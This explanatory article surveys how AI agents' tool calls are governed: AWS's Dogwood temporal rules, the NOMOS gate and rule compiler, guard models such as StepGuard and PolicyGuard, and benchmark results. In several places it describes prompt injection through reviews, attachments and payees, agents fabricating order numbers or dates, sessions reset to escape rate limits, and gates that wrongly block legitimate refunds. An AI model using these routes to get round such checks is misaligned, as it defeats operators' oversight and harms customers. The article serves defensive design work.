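InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports that AWS released the Dogwood language as open source in the summer of 2026. A Dogwood rule is a Cedar rule with an extra block of conditions about earlier events. When a request arrives, the engine evaluates those conditions against the recorded history and adds the result to the request. Cedar then decides as usual.

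AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists three kinds of event. AgentCore records a request when it authorises a call, a response when the tool returns successfully, and an error when a rule denies the call or the tool fails. A rule that permits a refund only after the agent has looked up the same order would look roughly like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
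when temporal {
    formerly within 1h Action::"look_up_order"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        output.orderId: context.input.orderId }
};
```

The last condition checks that the order number in the proposed refund matches the one the look-up tool returned, so the agent can't obtain a refund for an order number it has made up. The shop also needs a plain rule that permits look-ups, because a denied look-up never produces a response.

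AWS illustrates several other patterns with bank transfers. These are the equivalents for refunds:

| Kind of rule | Rule for refunds | Events it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | Permit a refund only if a look-up returned the same order in the past hour | Responses |
| Single-use approval | Permit a refund only if an approval came within the past hour and no refund has succeeded since | Responses |
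| Rate limit | Forbid a refund if it is more than the third request in five minutes | Requests |
| Running total | Forbid a refund if it brings the amount requested in the past five minutes to $3,000 or more | Requests |

A rule can fail if it checks for the wrong kind of event. Suppose the shop wants a minute's pause between refunds and forbids a refund if there was a refund request in the past minute. AgentCore includes the current request in the history, so the rule would match every request and block it. The rule has to check for a response instead. A running total has to use requests, because a sum of completed refunds omits any still in progress.

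The single-use approval works like the three-state automaton, but the gateway has no access to the conversation, so the shop would have to create an approval tool to record the customer's "yes". The chat application should call this tool, because if the model could call it, the model could approve its own refunds.

History lasts only for a session, which is a series of requests with the same session ID. The caller chooses this ID and sends it with each request. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a caller can therefore reset every count and total by starting a new session. AWS says its rate limit can shape the behaviour of a cooperative caller but won't stop a determined one. In the shop, the chat application should generate the ID and keep it where the model can't access it.

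AWS documents several other limits:

- A policy engine can hold 25 temporal rules, each with at most three temporal operators, and no condition can look back more than 24 hours.
- Adding or changing a temporal rule ends all the engine's active sessions. The next request in each session fails, and the replacement session has an empty history, so a customer who has just confirmed a refund would have to do so again.
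- The gateway and its tools must be in the same AWS account and region.

These rules therefore cannot enforce a limit of two refunds per customer per month on their own, because the limit applies across separate conversations and over a period longer than the 24-hour window. The shop would have to count each customer's monthly refunds in its own database and supply the count to the enforcer as a fact.

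Adding history also loses some of Cedar's advantages. InfoQ notes that evaluation time for a temporal condition can depend on the length of the event log, and that Cedar's automated analysis does not work on these conditions. Operators can see the evaluation time in AgentCore's metrics, but AWS publishes no typical figure. Anyone running Dogwood outside AgentCore has to build and secure the event log, and AWS offers the public interpreter only for testing.

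### Where a rule's facts come from

Even a correct rule gives a wrong decision if its facts are false. AWS points out that in its example, the customer's tier comes from a signed identity token that the model cannot alter, but the model writes the tool's inputs. A rule that limits the refund amount can safely use the amount the model writes, because the tool will pay out exactly that amount. But the 90-day rule above also reads the order date from the tool's inputs, so a model can get a refund for an old order allowed by supplying a recent date. The enforcer should take the date from the order database instead.

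*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes an enforcer that applies this principle throughout. A language model and a set of automatic checks prepare its rules beforehand from a written policy. At run time, the gate takes a tool's name, its arguments and a store of facts, and either allows the call or returns an error that names the rule and quotes the policy sentence behind it. The store accepts facts only from the fields of real tool results and from the user's own messages. If a hidden instruction in a product review leads the agent to claim that the customer has approved a refund, that claim never enters the store, so the gate still has no approval on record.

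The gate allows one write (a call that changes data) per confirmation. If the write fails, the agent has to ask again before retrying. Yu and colleagues argue that an agent that retries on its own can drift far from what the user approved. AWS's single-use rule is more lenient, because only a successful call uses up the approval.

Under the stricter rule, a customer returning two items has to answer a second question. In simulated conversations from τ²-bench, missing confirmations accounted for 61 per cent of the gate's 226 blocks in the airline setting and 84 per cent of its 208 blocks in retail. Some of those users had already agreed to a group of changes with one "yes". The policy can be read as allowing this or as requiring a separate confirmation for each change. A language model that reviewed a sample of the refusals considered one confirmation enough for an announced group of changes.

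User messages are harder for a program to interpret than database fields. For a banking agent, the gate treats a payment as requested if the user named the recipient or has paid that recipient before. In 8 of 288 test cases with prompt injection, the injected instructions led the agent to send money to a payee the user had paid before, and the gate allowed it. The facts in the store were accurate, but they did not establish that the user had asked for that payment. Tool results are also a weak point, because an attacker could change the fields that the gate reads. Yu and colleagues tested only an attacker who asserted false facts in text.

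Sometimes a fact is missing altogether. NOMOS has two types of rule. A precondition blocks a call until its predicate is true, and a prohibition blocks a call while its predicate is true. The shop could prevent double refunds with either type:

| What the store contains | Precondition: "the order has not been refunded" | Prohibition: "the order has been refunded" |
|---|---|---|
| The order has not been refunded | Allow | Allow |
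| The order has been refunded | Block | Block |
| Nothing about refunds | Block | Allow |

The two rules give the same result whenever the store contains the fact. When it doesn't, neither predicate is true, so the precondition fails closed and blocks the refund, while the prohibition fails open and allows it. NOMOS therefore prefers preconditions for confirmation and authorisation.

Cedar has a similar asymmetry. Its validator requires a policy to test that an optional field is present before using it. A rule that forbids refunds when a fraud flag is present and true will not match if the flag is missing, so it will not block the refund. The shop could instead permit refunds only when the flag is present and false, but an outage at the fraud service would then stop all refunds.

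### Speed

Yu and colleagues report that their gate takes 3 microseconds on average to decide. They measured this by replaying 1,801 recorded tool calls through a single-threaded Python program. The gate stores facts as tool results arrive, so the facts it needed were already in memory. The cloud infrastructure system by He and Yu spends 2.1 milliseconds per check fetching the current state. Much of the difference in speed between rule systems comes from how they get their facts, and stored facts can go out of date.

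AgentWall guards agents on a person's own computer by passing each call through a local proxy, which compares it with a file of rules and allows it, denies it or asks the user (Aravind, 2026). Aravind reports a mean check time of 0.198 milliseconds across 14 hand-made cases on a Mac, such as reading a private login key or deleting a database table. The reported p95 of 0.745 milliseconds is the slowest case, because there were so few. The check can therefore take well under a millisecond, but the test provides little evidence about rare delays or performance on a busy system.

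AgentWall made the expected decision in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other, the agent proposed to delete a folder of temporary files with `rm -rf /tmp/test`. AgentWall should have asked the user, but it denied the command because a rule against `rm -rf /`, which would erase the whole disk, matched any command starting with those characters. This text matching is fast, but it doesn't account for what the command does.

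At these speeds, the evaluation itself adds almost nothing to the time a user waits for an agent. Yu and colleagues' simulated airline conversations took 21.3 seconds on average with the gate and 20.1 without it. A few microseconds per call can't explain the 1.2-second difference. The extra turns after a refusal are a more likely cause, though conversations also vary from run to run.

### Effects on completed tasks

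*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), a workshop paper, examines whether fixed rules help an agent finish its work. It uses the airline setting of τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, so an agent can cancel a ticket against the policy without getting an error. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78 per cent of failures were silent in this way.

The researchers wrote four checks, or gates, by hand. Each reads the airline's database before a write and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The gates block ineligible cancellations, baggage changes that break the allowance rules, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to a record that the agent hasn't read.

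With the gates in place, the agent completed 42.0 per cent of 250 runs, up from 29.6 per cent without them. A repeat with three times as many runs showed almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. The share of tasks the agent completed on all five attempts also rose, from 8 to 26 per cent. Most of the improvement was in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, as expected if the gates caused it.

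Reddy and colleagues checked how often the gates were right by comparing the blocked calls with the benchmark's reference solutions. They counted a block as wrong if the reference solution included the same call.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 |

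The baggage gate was wrong 95 per cent of the time. It made the same wrong decisions consistently, and only the audit exposed them. Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate, but their figures support this only weakly. When they tested a set of five gates with one removed at a time, removing the cancellation gate lowered success by only 2 points, and removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. Differences this small could be due to chance, since the uncertainty interval for the overall gain runs from 4 to 21 points.

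Reading facts from the database helped in one task, where the user gave the agent false information to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. In another task, the agent ran into the same refusal repeatedly, never found a permitted alternative, and failed all five attempts.

These gates fail open, meaning that if one crashes, the call goes ahead. A missing database field that crashed a gate would therefore let through a call the gate is meant to block. The researchers tested the gates on tasks they had available while writing them, and some of the gain may come from the explanations given with each refusal. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers did not repeat that test, and OpenAI has since replaced both models.

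In τ²-bench's retail setting, gates did not improve success, which fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent over 64 runs. The drop could be chance, and Reddy and colleagues attribute it largely to a bug in a gate. The retail tools already reject many forbidden calls, for example by checking an order's status before cancelling it, so the gates mostly repeated existing checks. But most of the NOMOS gate's blocks in the same setting were for missing confirmations, which a tool cannot detect from an order number and an amount. A shop whose refund tool already checks for delivery would therefore gain little from a rule on delivery status, but it would still need a rule on the customer's consent.

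## Checks made by a language model

The shop's refund rule requires the customer to have confirmed the details. Customers might write "yes", "go on then" or "yes, but put it on my new card", and the last isn't consent to the refund the agent described. A program that searches for the word "yes" would still accept it. A guard model, which judges the call in context, can distinguish these replies, but it takes much longer than a fixed rule and its answers are less predictable.

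### What a guard model reads and returns

The guard model in *StepGuard* has four billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Before each tool call, it reads the user's request, the agent's earlier calls and their results, the proposed call and the list of available tools. It then writes four to seven sentences analysing where the call's details came from, whose goal the call serves, what would happen if it ran, and whether the user's authorisation covers that. After this analysis, it gives a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" and names the source of any risk, such as prompt injection. If the verdict is "unsafe", the enforcer blocks the call and tells the agent to reconsider.

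StepGuard writes its analysis before its verdict so that the analysis can influence the verdict. This works because a language model generates each word from the text before it.

StepGuard's developers trained it on 7,000 synthetic examples. They generated sequences in which an agent takes an unsafe step, then rewrote each one from that step on so the agent refuses or finds a safe alternative. They also added harmless tasks that use the same tools, so the model would not learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.

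### Prefill and decoding

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A check has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes its whole input, and the hardware can handle many tokens in parallel because all the text is already available. In the second, called decoding, the model generates its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The delay is roughly:

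delay ≈ prefill time + (output tokens × time per token)

Most of StepGuard's delay probably comes from writing the analysis. On AgentDojo, StepGuard took 599.9 milliseconds per check and generated 195.5 tokens on average. Each token took at most 3.1 milliseconds, assuming prefill took no time. If prefill took a plausible 50 milliseconds, each token took 2.8 milliseconds, and the same model would need only 78 milliseconds, including prefill, to produce ten tokens.

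Model size also affects the delay. TS-Guard, which has seven billion parameters, took 916.3 milliseconds in the same test and generated 221.5 tokens. It generated slightly more tokens than StepGuard, but most of the extra delay came from the longer time per token.

StepGuard ran an average of 4.22 checks per AgentDojo task, which took 2.53 seconds in total, or 7.24 per cent of the task's running time. The percentage is low partly because the agent was slow. If the agent finished its own work in half the time, the same checks would take up about 13 per cent of the running time.

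StepGuard correctly classified 95.7 per cent of proposed actions in test cases drawn from AgentDojo and 73.8 per cent in those drawn from AgentHarm, a test suite in which users ask agents to do harmful things. The average was 84.8 per cent. The developers also used StepGuard to check the actions of a working agent. The table below includes AgentDyn, another prompt-injection suite, which has longer and less predictable tasks.

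| Test suite | Attack success or harm score, without and with StepGuard | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with StepGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% → 1.2% | 89.7% → 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% → 9.3% | 73.3% → 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 → 3.4 | 70.9% → 52.8% |

StepGuard stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks without impairing the agent's ordinary work, but on AgentHarm it prevented the agent from completing about a quarter of the legitimate tasks it had completed without the guard. The developers examined 575 of StepGuard's errors by hand. Of the 307 false alarms among them, 134 involved legitimate uses of sensitive tools, a mistake that the harmless training examples were meant to prevent. A refund tool is sensitive, so the shop can expect StepGuard to block some legitimate refunds.

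### Replacing the written analysis

The formula suggests that a guard could be much faster if it reasoned in fewer steps. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) describes a guard that does this without giving up reasoning altogether. For each check, the guard receives the operator's policy as a numbered list, so the operator can change the policy without retraining the model.

An ordinary language model computes an internal state, which is a long list of numbers, and uses it to choose a token. It then takes that token as the next input. During its analysis, LPG skips the choice of a token and passes the state through a small learned function to produce the next input directly:

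next input = Proj(current state)

Each such input is called a latent token. LPG uses ten of them to infer the user's intent and the relevant policy clauses, then generates a short text verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 3". It still produces the latent tokens one at a time, but this is faster than writing out an analysis because it takes far fewer steps.

Latent tokens have no readable content that a trainer could mark as right or wrong, so Li and colleagues first trained a teacher model that writes out its reasoning. They then trained LPG to match the teacher's internal state where the verdict begins, and to keep enough information in the latent tokens to reconstruct a summary of the teacher's reasoning. When they left out matching the teacher's state, accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points.

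LPG ran about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a general model of similar size that writes long explanations before answering. LPG's accuracy averaged 84.5 per cent across tests of policy enforcement, and its F1 score was 77.9 per cent. An F1 score is high only if a guard catches most violations and raises few false alarms. Speed was measured on one case at a time, so the result doesn't show how LPG would perform on a busy server. The tests concerned the content of conversations, so LPG's accuracy on tool calls could be different.

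The operator loses the written explanation. If LPG blocks a refund under clause 3, the shop can check whether clause 3 is relevant, but it can't find out which part of the conversation led to the verdict.

### Generating a single token

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard in production at Uber that generates a single token, meaning "allow" or "block". Nearly all of the delay therefore comes from prefill rather than decoding.

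Pal and colleagues also reduced the prefill time. About 93 per cent of the input tokens belong to a preamble of instructions and policy that is the same for every request. The server processes this preamble once and keeps the results in memory, so each new check processes only the user's message or the agent's reply. The server also rejects any input longer than 4,096 tokens before the model processes it. This limit affected 2.1 per cent of production traffic.

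On one processor handling between 5 and 50 requests per second, the median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds and the p90 was 57 to 61 milliseconds. The p99 rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds as the load increased. These times cover only the call to the model, not the network or the rest of the application. Pal and colleagues had also tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic over the internet, but network and serving delays kept them from reliably meeting a 100-millisecond target.

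The model that Uber chose has 30 billion parameters but uses only about three billion for each token, which makes it nearly as fast as a much smaller model. In an earlier comparison, it had a median delay of 95 milliseconds and approved 99 to 100 per cent of legitimate requests. A model with three billion parameters took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49 to 67 per cent.

Persona Guardrail was correct in 95.9 per cent of cases on a benchmark that Pal and colleagues built, compared with 85.7 per cent for the same model with only a general description of the agent. The improvement came from a list of permitted kinds of request. With the list, the guard caught 93.5 per cent of harmless but out-of-scope requests, such as asking a banking agent to book a hotel, up from 57.3 per cent. Pal and colleagues based the benchmark's labels on the same list, which makes the test easier than one with independently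 written labels.

Persona Guardrail checks the user's request and the agent's final reply, but not the tool calls in between. It could therefore approve a customer's question about a kettle and miss a refund that the agent issues after reading a malicious attachment. Checking each tool call this way would require a longer input, because the guard would also need the conversation and the tool results.

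The server could still reuse much of its work, since each check's conversation begins with the same text as the previous one. But it can reuse work only up to the first difference between the two inputs. StepGuard's prompt puts the list of tools after the conversation and the proposed call, so the server has to process the list again at every check, even if the list never changes during a task.

### Reading the whole conversation

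*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a verifier that checks more thoroughly but takes longer. It runs only when the agent proposes to change data, so an order look-up goes ahead unchecked. For a refund, the verifier would read the entire conversation, the company's policy and a checklist that a language model had prepared beforehand for the refund tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it tells the agent what to do next, such as asking the customer to confirm the destination card.

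Kang and colleagues tested the verifier on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, using the same model as both agent and verifier. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 46 to 58 per cent with GPT 5.4, from 72 to 78 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48 to 60 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the gain came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse the customer's request. With the verifier, all three agents handled all of these correctly in every attempt. Results barely changed on the 26 tasks that required a change to a booking.

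In another experiment, Kang and colleagues tested how much the verifier relies on the conversation. They used a version without the checklist and removed the messages between customer and agent from its input, leaving the policy and the tool results. The agent then failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change. With the messages restored, it succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts.

The best timing evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who built the competing NOMOS gate. They wrote their own version of the PolicyGuard verifier and ran it in 250 simulated airline conversations. Conversations averaged 37.1 seconds, 74 per cent longer than the 21.3 seconds with their gate. The verifier made 347 model calls, about 1.4 per conversation. If those calls caused the whole difference, each took about 11 seconds. Some of the extra time may have come from the conversations going differently,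 because the two systems don't block the same actions.

The formula predicts a slow check for this design, since the verifier reads a long input and writes a finding for each requirement. The exact figure depends on the model and the server, and Yu and colleagues had an interest in the comparison. They did report that the agent succeeded about as often with the verifier (47.2 per cent of attempts) as with their gate (47.6 per cent). When they replaced the verifier's model with one they could run locally, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts fell from 38 to 16 per cent, so an operator can't assume that a cheaper model will work as well.

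### How reliable the verdicts are

Yu and colleagues also ran an audit that shows what kinds of mistakes a capable model makes. They had written rules by hand to count policy violations in their experiments. To check these rules, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the conversations leading up to 160 tool calls and asked whether each call complied with the policy clauses the rules covered. The model gave a verdict on 159 of them and disagreed with the rules on 77. The researchers then checked each disagreement against the record.

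| Reason for the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The model was wrong about a fact that the record settles | 30 |
| The policy can be read in more than one way | 43 |
| The rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

Many of the factual errors were simple mistakes about dates and sums, which a fixed rule handles easily. In seven cases, the model objected to a cabin change because nobody had verified whether the customer had already flown part of the trip, although every flight was still in the future. In four, it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. In six, it overlooked a wrong baggage charge.

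The 30 errors can't be used to estimate an error rate for everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many calls that their rules had marked as violations. They also examined only the disagreements, so the table omits any mistake that the model and the rules shared. Newer models than Sonnet 4.5 are available, and a checklist like PolicyGuard's might have prevented some of the errors. Still, the audit is a good reason not to ask a model for a fact that the enforcer can look up.

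The 43 differences of interpretation are not clearly mistakes by either side. Of these, 24 again concerned whether one "yes" covers a group of changes. The other 19 concerned whether the agent had listed the details properly before asking for confirmation. The rules did not test this because the researchers thought a program could not check it.

A guard model's verdict may depend less on the written policy than its operator expects. Li and colleagues took cases that violated a policy, deleted only the violated clauses, which made "safe" the correct verdict, and ran the guards again. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to enforce written policies, changed its verdict in only 36 per cent of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 64 per cent, and in 82 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first. Reordering the clauses also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent. If the shop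 dropped its rule about gift cards, a guard like this might still block refunds to them, whereas a rule engine stops enforcing a rule as soon as the operator removes it.

Customers who persist after a refusal are a further difficulty. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers of an online shop who try to talk an agent into breaking its policy, for example by sending a new gift card to an outside email address without the required approval. When the agent refuses, the customer changes tactics and may plead urgency or claim that another agent has already agreed. The benchmark also counts it as a failure if the agent resists the attack but doesn't complete a legitimate alternative. Across six models, two runtime defences reduced the failure rate by only 8.35 to 9.41 per cent on average.

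### What a model can judge that a predicate cannot

Kang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the requirements in the airline policy concern the procedure for making a change, such as obtaining consent, looking up records first and summarising the details. A program can check whether a look-up took place, but deciding whether the customer understood and accepted a summary requires interpreting what the customer wrote.

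A model can also judge whether an action serves the user's purpose. If a customer asks the agent to follow the return instructions in an attached letter, some instructions in the letter are part of the task and others could be an attack, but no field distinguishes them. Similarly, no field records whether a customer's complaint amounts to a report of damage. An operator can have a rule call a model for just these conditions and keep fixed rules for everything else.

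A model can check calls against the policy itself, so it may apply requirements that the rules omit. When Yu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the full airline and retail policies, it flagged 14 calls that their rules had passed, based on clauses that the rules did not cover. It flagged one of them because the agent had not recalculated a price.

A language model can also detect rules that are too strict. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy booking but allows the customer to move to a better cabin on the same flights. A NOMOS rule blocked both, which caused four wrong refusals in a replay of recorded conversations. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified three of the four upgrades as permitted but misinterpreted the clause in the fourth case.

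## Turning written policies into rules before deployment

The NOMOS gate decides in microseconds because it applies rules compiled in advance from the written policy. A language model does part of the compiling and makes mistakes. A mistake in a compiled rule recurs at every call the rule covers, whereas a guard model's mistake affects only one call. But the operator can look for faults in the rules before deploying the agent.

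### One sentence through a compiler

The retail policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, by finding a user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. Yu and colleagues built a compiler that takes a sentence like this through four passes:

1. *Parse* splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each one came from.
2. *Extract* gives each clause to a language model, which proposes rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds". For the authentication clause, the model proposed blocking every tool while the user is unauthenticated.
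3. *Resolve* compares each proposed rule, or candidate, with the list of available tools, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. *Materialize* writes the remaining rules to a file, each with the policy sentence behind it, and reports every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a model, which in the main experiments was gemma-4-26B. The researchers ran this open model on their own hardware, so the policy never left the premises. Compiling the airline policy took 40 model calls.

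In this pass, the model has to pick each condition from a fixed list, and a program then works out whether the rule is a prohibition or a precondition. When the model wrote rules freely in an earlier version, some came out backwards and blocked the permitted case. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, the compiler repeats the extraction five times and keeps a pairing of condition and tool only if most runs produced it.

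People still have to write the list of conditions. The τ²-bench list has 34 conditions for three settings, and a short program evaluates each one. The compiler can't make a rule from a policy sentence that matches no condition on the list. If the shop added a sentence limiting refunds to the purchase price, it would have no effect until somebody also wrote a condition that compares the two amounts.

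### Checks on tool names and arguments

The third pass doesn't read the policy. It uses the tools' published descriptions and two tables that people prepare along with the conditions. One table lists the tools that can lift a block, and the other lists the arguments that a condition needs. With these, each check is a simple operation on sets:

```
S        the tools that exist in this setting
W        the tools in S that change data
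T        the tools that the candidate would block
Enable   the tools that can lift the block
Reads    the arguments that the condition needs
Args(t)  the arguments that tool t accepts

1. If Enable ≠ ∅ and Enable ∩ S = ∅, reject the candidate.
2. T ← T ∩ S
3. If the condition is a user confirmation, T ← T ∩ W.
4. If Reads ≠ ∅, remove from T every t with Reads ∩ Args(t) = ∅.
5. T ← T \ Enable
6. If T = ∅, reject the candidate.
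```

For the authentication candidate, T starts as the full set of retail tools. Enable contains the only two tools in the setting that can authenticate a user, `find_user_id_by_email` and `find_user_id_by_name_zip`. Both exist, so the candidate passes step 1. Step 3 doesn't apply because authentication is not a confirmation, and step 4 removes nothing because the condition needs no argument. Step 5 removes the two look-up tools from T.

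Without step 5, the rule would deadlock every conversation, because the agent has to look up a customer to authenticate them and the rule would block the look-up until they were authenticated. The repaired rule requires authentication for ten tools, including the ones that read orders and process returns, but not for the two look-ups.

The airline policy produced other faults. One candidate blocked tools until the user was authenticated, but the airline setting has no authentication tool, so the block could never end (step 1). Another required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only read or calculate, so the agent would have had to ask permission to check a flight's status (step 3). Five candidates attached the travel insurance clause to the tool that changes flights, but that tool doesn't accept the argument the condition needs (step 4).

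A condition can also fail in the opposite direction, and never block anything, when a tool lacks the argument it reads. Yu and colleagues found this when they compiled rules for AgentDojo's team-messaging agent without an argument check. One condition read an argument called `recipient` to test whether the user had named the recipient. The compiler attached it to tools that have no such argument, including the one that posts to a channel. The rule looked sensible in the file but blocked nothing, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded through those tools. When a check replaced the condition with a broader one, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

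The checks take milliseconds, and the gate repeats most of them whenever it loads a rule file, so they also cover rules edited by hand. But the deadlock check examines only one rule at a time. Suppose one rule blocks the order look-up until the customer is authenticated, and another blocks authentication until the agent has looked up the order. Each rule passes the check, but together they stop the agent completely. Yu and colleagues built such a pair from their own conditions, and the gate loaded it without an error.

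### How often extraction goes wrong

Yu and colleagues counted the faults in every candidate from their airline and retail compilations.

| Fault | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that could lift the block | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Needs an argument that the tool doesn't accept | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the setting can lift the block | 5 | 0 |
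| Covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

The candidates come from five readings of the same policy, so a mistake the model repeats counts each time. After repairs and rejections, the compiler merged duplicates and dropped four candidates that most readings did not support. This left ten rules for the airline and five for the shop. The faulty rules named real tools and would have loaded normally. No candidate was rejected for naming a nonexistent tool, an error people might expect from a language model.

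The researchers repeated the airline extraction with a frontier model, at a cost of $1.02. It made the same kinds of mistake as the smaller model, though apparently less often. Six of its 91 candidate rules needed an argument that their tool doesn't accept. One finished rule required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could run, which would have disabled the agent by refusing every call. The gate's check at loading removed that rule.

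To test the effect of the checks, the researchers froze one set of candidates for each setting and compiled it repeatedly with different checks switched off. With no checks, the compiler produced 14 airline rules, of which 8 could not work, and 5 retail rules, of which 3 could not work, including the authentication deadlock. With all checks on, it produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, and all of them could work. This success is close to guaranteed, because the researchers' definition of a rule that can't work covers much the same faults as the checks. The result without checks is more informative, since it shows that most of the rules compiled that way were useless or harmful.

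### Replaying recorded conversations

A rule can pass every check on names and arguments and still have the wrong meaning. In a trial compilation for τ²-bench's telecom setting, the policy required the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule names a real tool and uses valid arguments, so the third pass did not flag it.

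Yu and colleagues catch such rules by replaying recorded conversations in which the agent worked without a gate. They run the compiled rules over each tool call, updating the gate's facts and confirmations as in a live conversation, and note which calls the gate would have refused. A sound rule should rarely block calls in conversations where the agent completed its task. For each pairing of a rule with a tool, they therefore calculate the share of calls in those conversations that would have been refused, and flag the pairing for repair if the share is at least 90 per cent.

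The overdue-bill rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9 per cent) in successful conversations. The same condition also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. It makes sense there because a customer should pay before getting the line back. Deleting the whole rule would have removed this useful restriction too, so the researchers flag individual pairings of a condition with a tool and leave the rest of the rule in place.

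The replay needs no model and no invented test cases, but it has blind spots:

- It can't detect a missing rule, or a rule that never blocks anything, because neither refuses any calls.
- It can't judge a rule for a tool that the agent never used. One airline rule guarded a tool for issuing travel certificates, and no successful conversation included a call to it.
- A successful conversation may contain calls that the policy forbids, so a refusal in the replay isn't necessarily wrong.
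- After a refusal, a live agent would try something else, while the recording continues as if the call had gone ahead. The replay therefore can't predict how many tasks the agent will complete with the gate in place.

The 90 per cent threshold is also questionable, because the researchers set it with the overdue-bill rule in mind. In the airline setting, the confirmation rule refused 5 of 6 bookings and the rules on flight changes refused 31 of 43 calls, but none of the pairings reached the threshold. Many of these refusals occurred because the gate requires a new "yes" for each change. However, the rule that wrongly blocked cabin upgrades on basic economy tickets was among those that passed.

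### What the compiled rules achieved

Yu and colleagues ran the agent with and without the gate in 250 airline and 456 retail conversations. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because calls that had already passed the compiled rules would show few violations if checked against the same rules again.

| | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes made | 353 | 116 |
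| Airline: changes that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Airline: rate if one "yes" may cover several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Retail: changes made | 611 | 582 |
| Retail: changes that broke the policy | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Retail: rate if one "yes" may cover several changes | 13.6% | 5.3% |

With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes, so its low violation rate is partly due to doing less. The share of attempts that succeeded still rose from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent, though this difference could be due to chance. The probability of succeeding three times out of three rose from 23 to 37 per cent, a statistically significant increase.

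Most of these gains could have come from preventing booking changes, rather than from the agent getting better at making them. With a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, the gated agent made 28 changes in 250 conversations, compared with 413 without the gate, and its success rate rose from 22.8 to 46.8 per cent. In at least 89 of its 117 successful conversations, the gated agent changed nothing.

The retail result is better evidence that the gate lets legitimate work through. With the gate, the agent made almost as many changes as before, violations fell from 188 to 40, and task success went from 52.4 to 50.2 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

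Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 were of two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One forbids exchanging an item for the same item, and the other restricts where a refund may go. The refund restriction is also one of the five conditions in the shop's refund rule, so a shop that relied on these compiled rules would have no protection against refunds to a stranger's card. Another 14 violations involved confirmation. The compiled confirmation rule did not cover the tool that changes a customer's address, and most of the 14 were calls to that tool or followed from one. In the last 5, the agent had not looked up the order first. All three airline violations concerned baggage charges.

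The hand-written rules also have gaps. The audit with Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that the original retail set missed violations of the same two clauses. When the researchers added the missing rules, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3 to 6.9 per cent, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. If a clause is missing from both sets, the gate doesn't enforce it and the measurement doesn't count violations of it. The compiler found candidate rules in only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy and 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy.

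Writing the rules by hand did not give better results. The agent succeeded in 42.8 per cent of attempts with 16 hand-written airline rules, 46.4 per cent with the frontier model's rules, and 47.6 per cent with the small model's ten rules. With only 50 tasks, the test could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. All of these results come from a preprint by employees of the company that owns NOMOS. They have published the enforced rules but not the compiler or the gate, so nobody else can rerun the compilation.

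### Proofs about the rule's code

NOMOS checks whether a rule can work, but not whether it has the right meaning. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, aim for a stronger assurance with a system built at Google. From a request in ordinary language, a model writes a Python function that decides whether an action may go ahead. A model also writes a contract for the function, consisting of conditions that must hold before it runs and conditions that must hold afterwards. A verification program called Nagini then tries to prove this statement:

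{C_pre} p {C_post}

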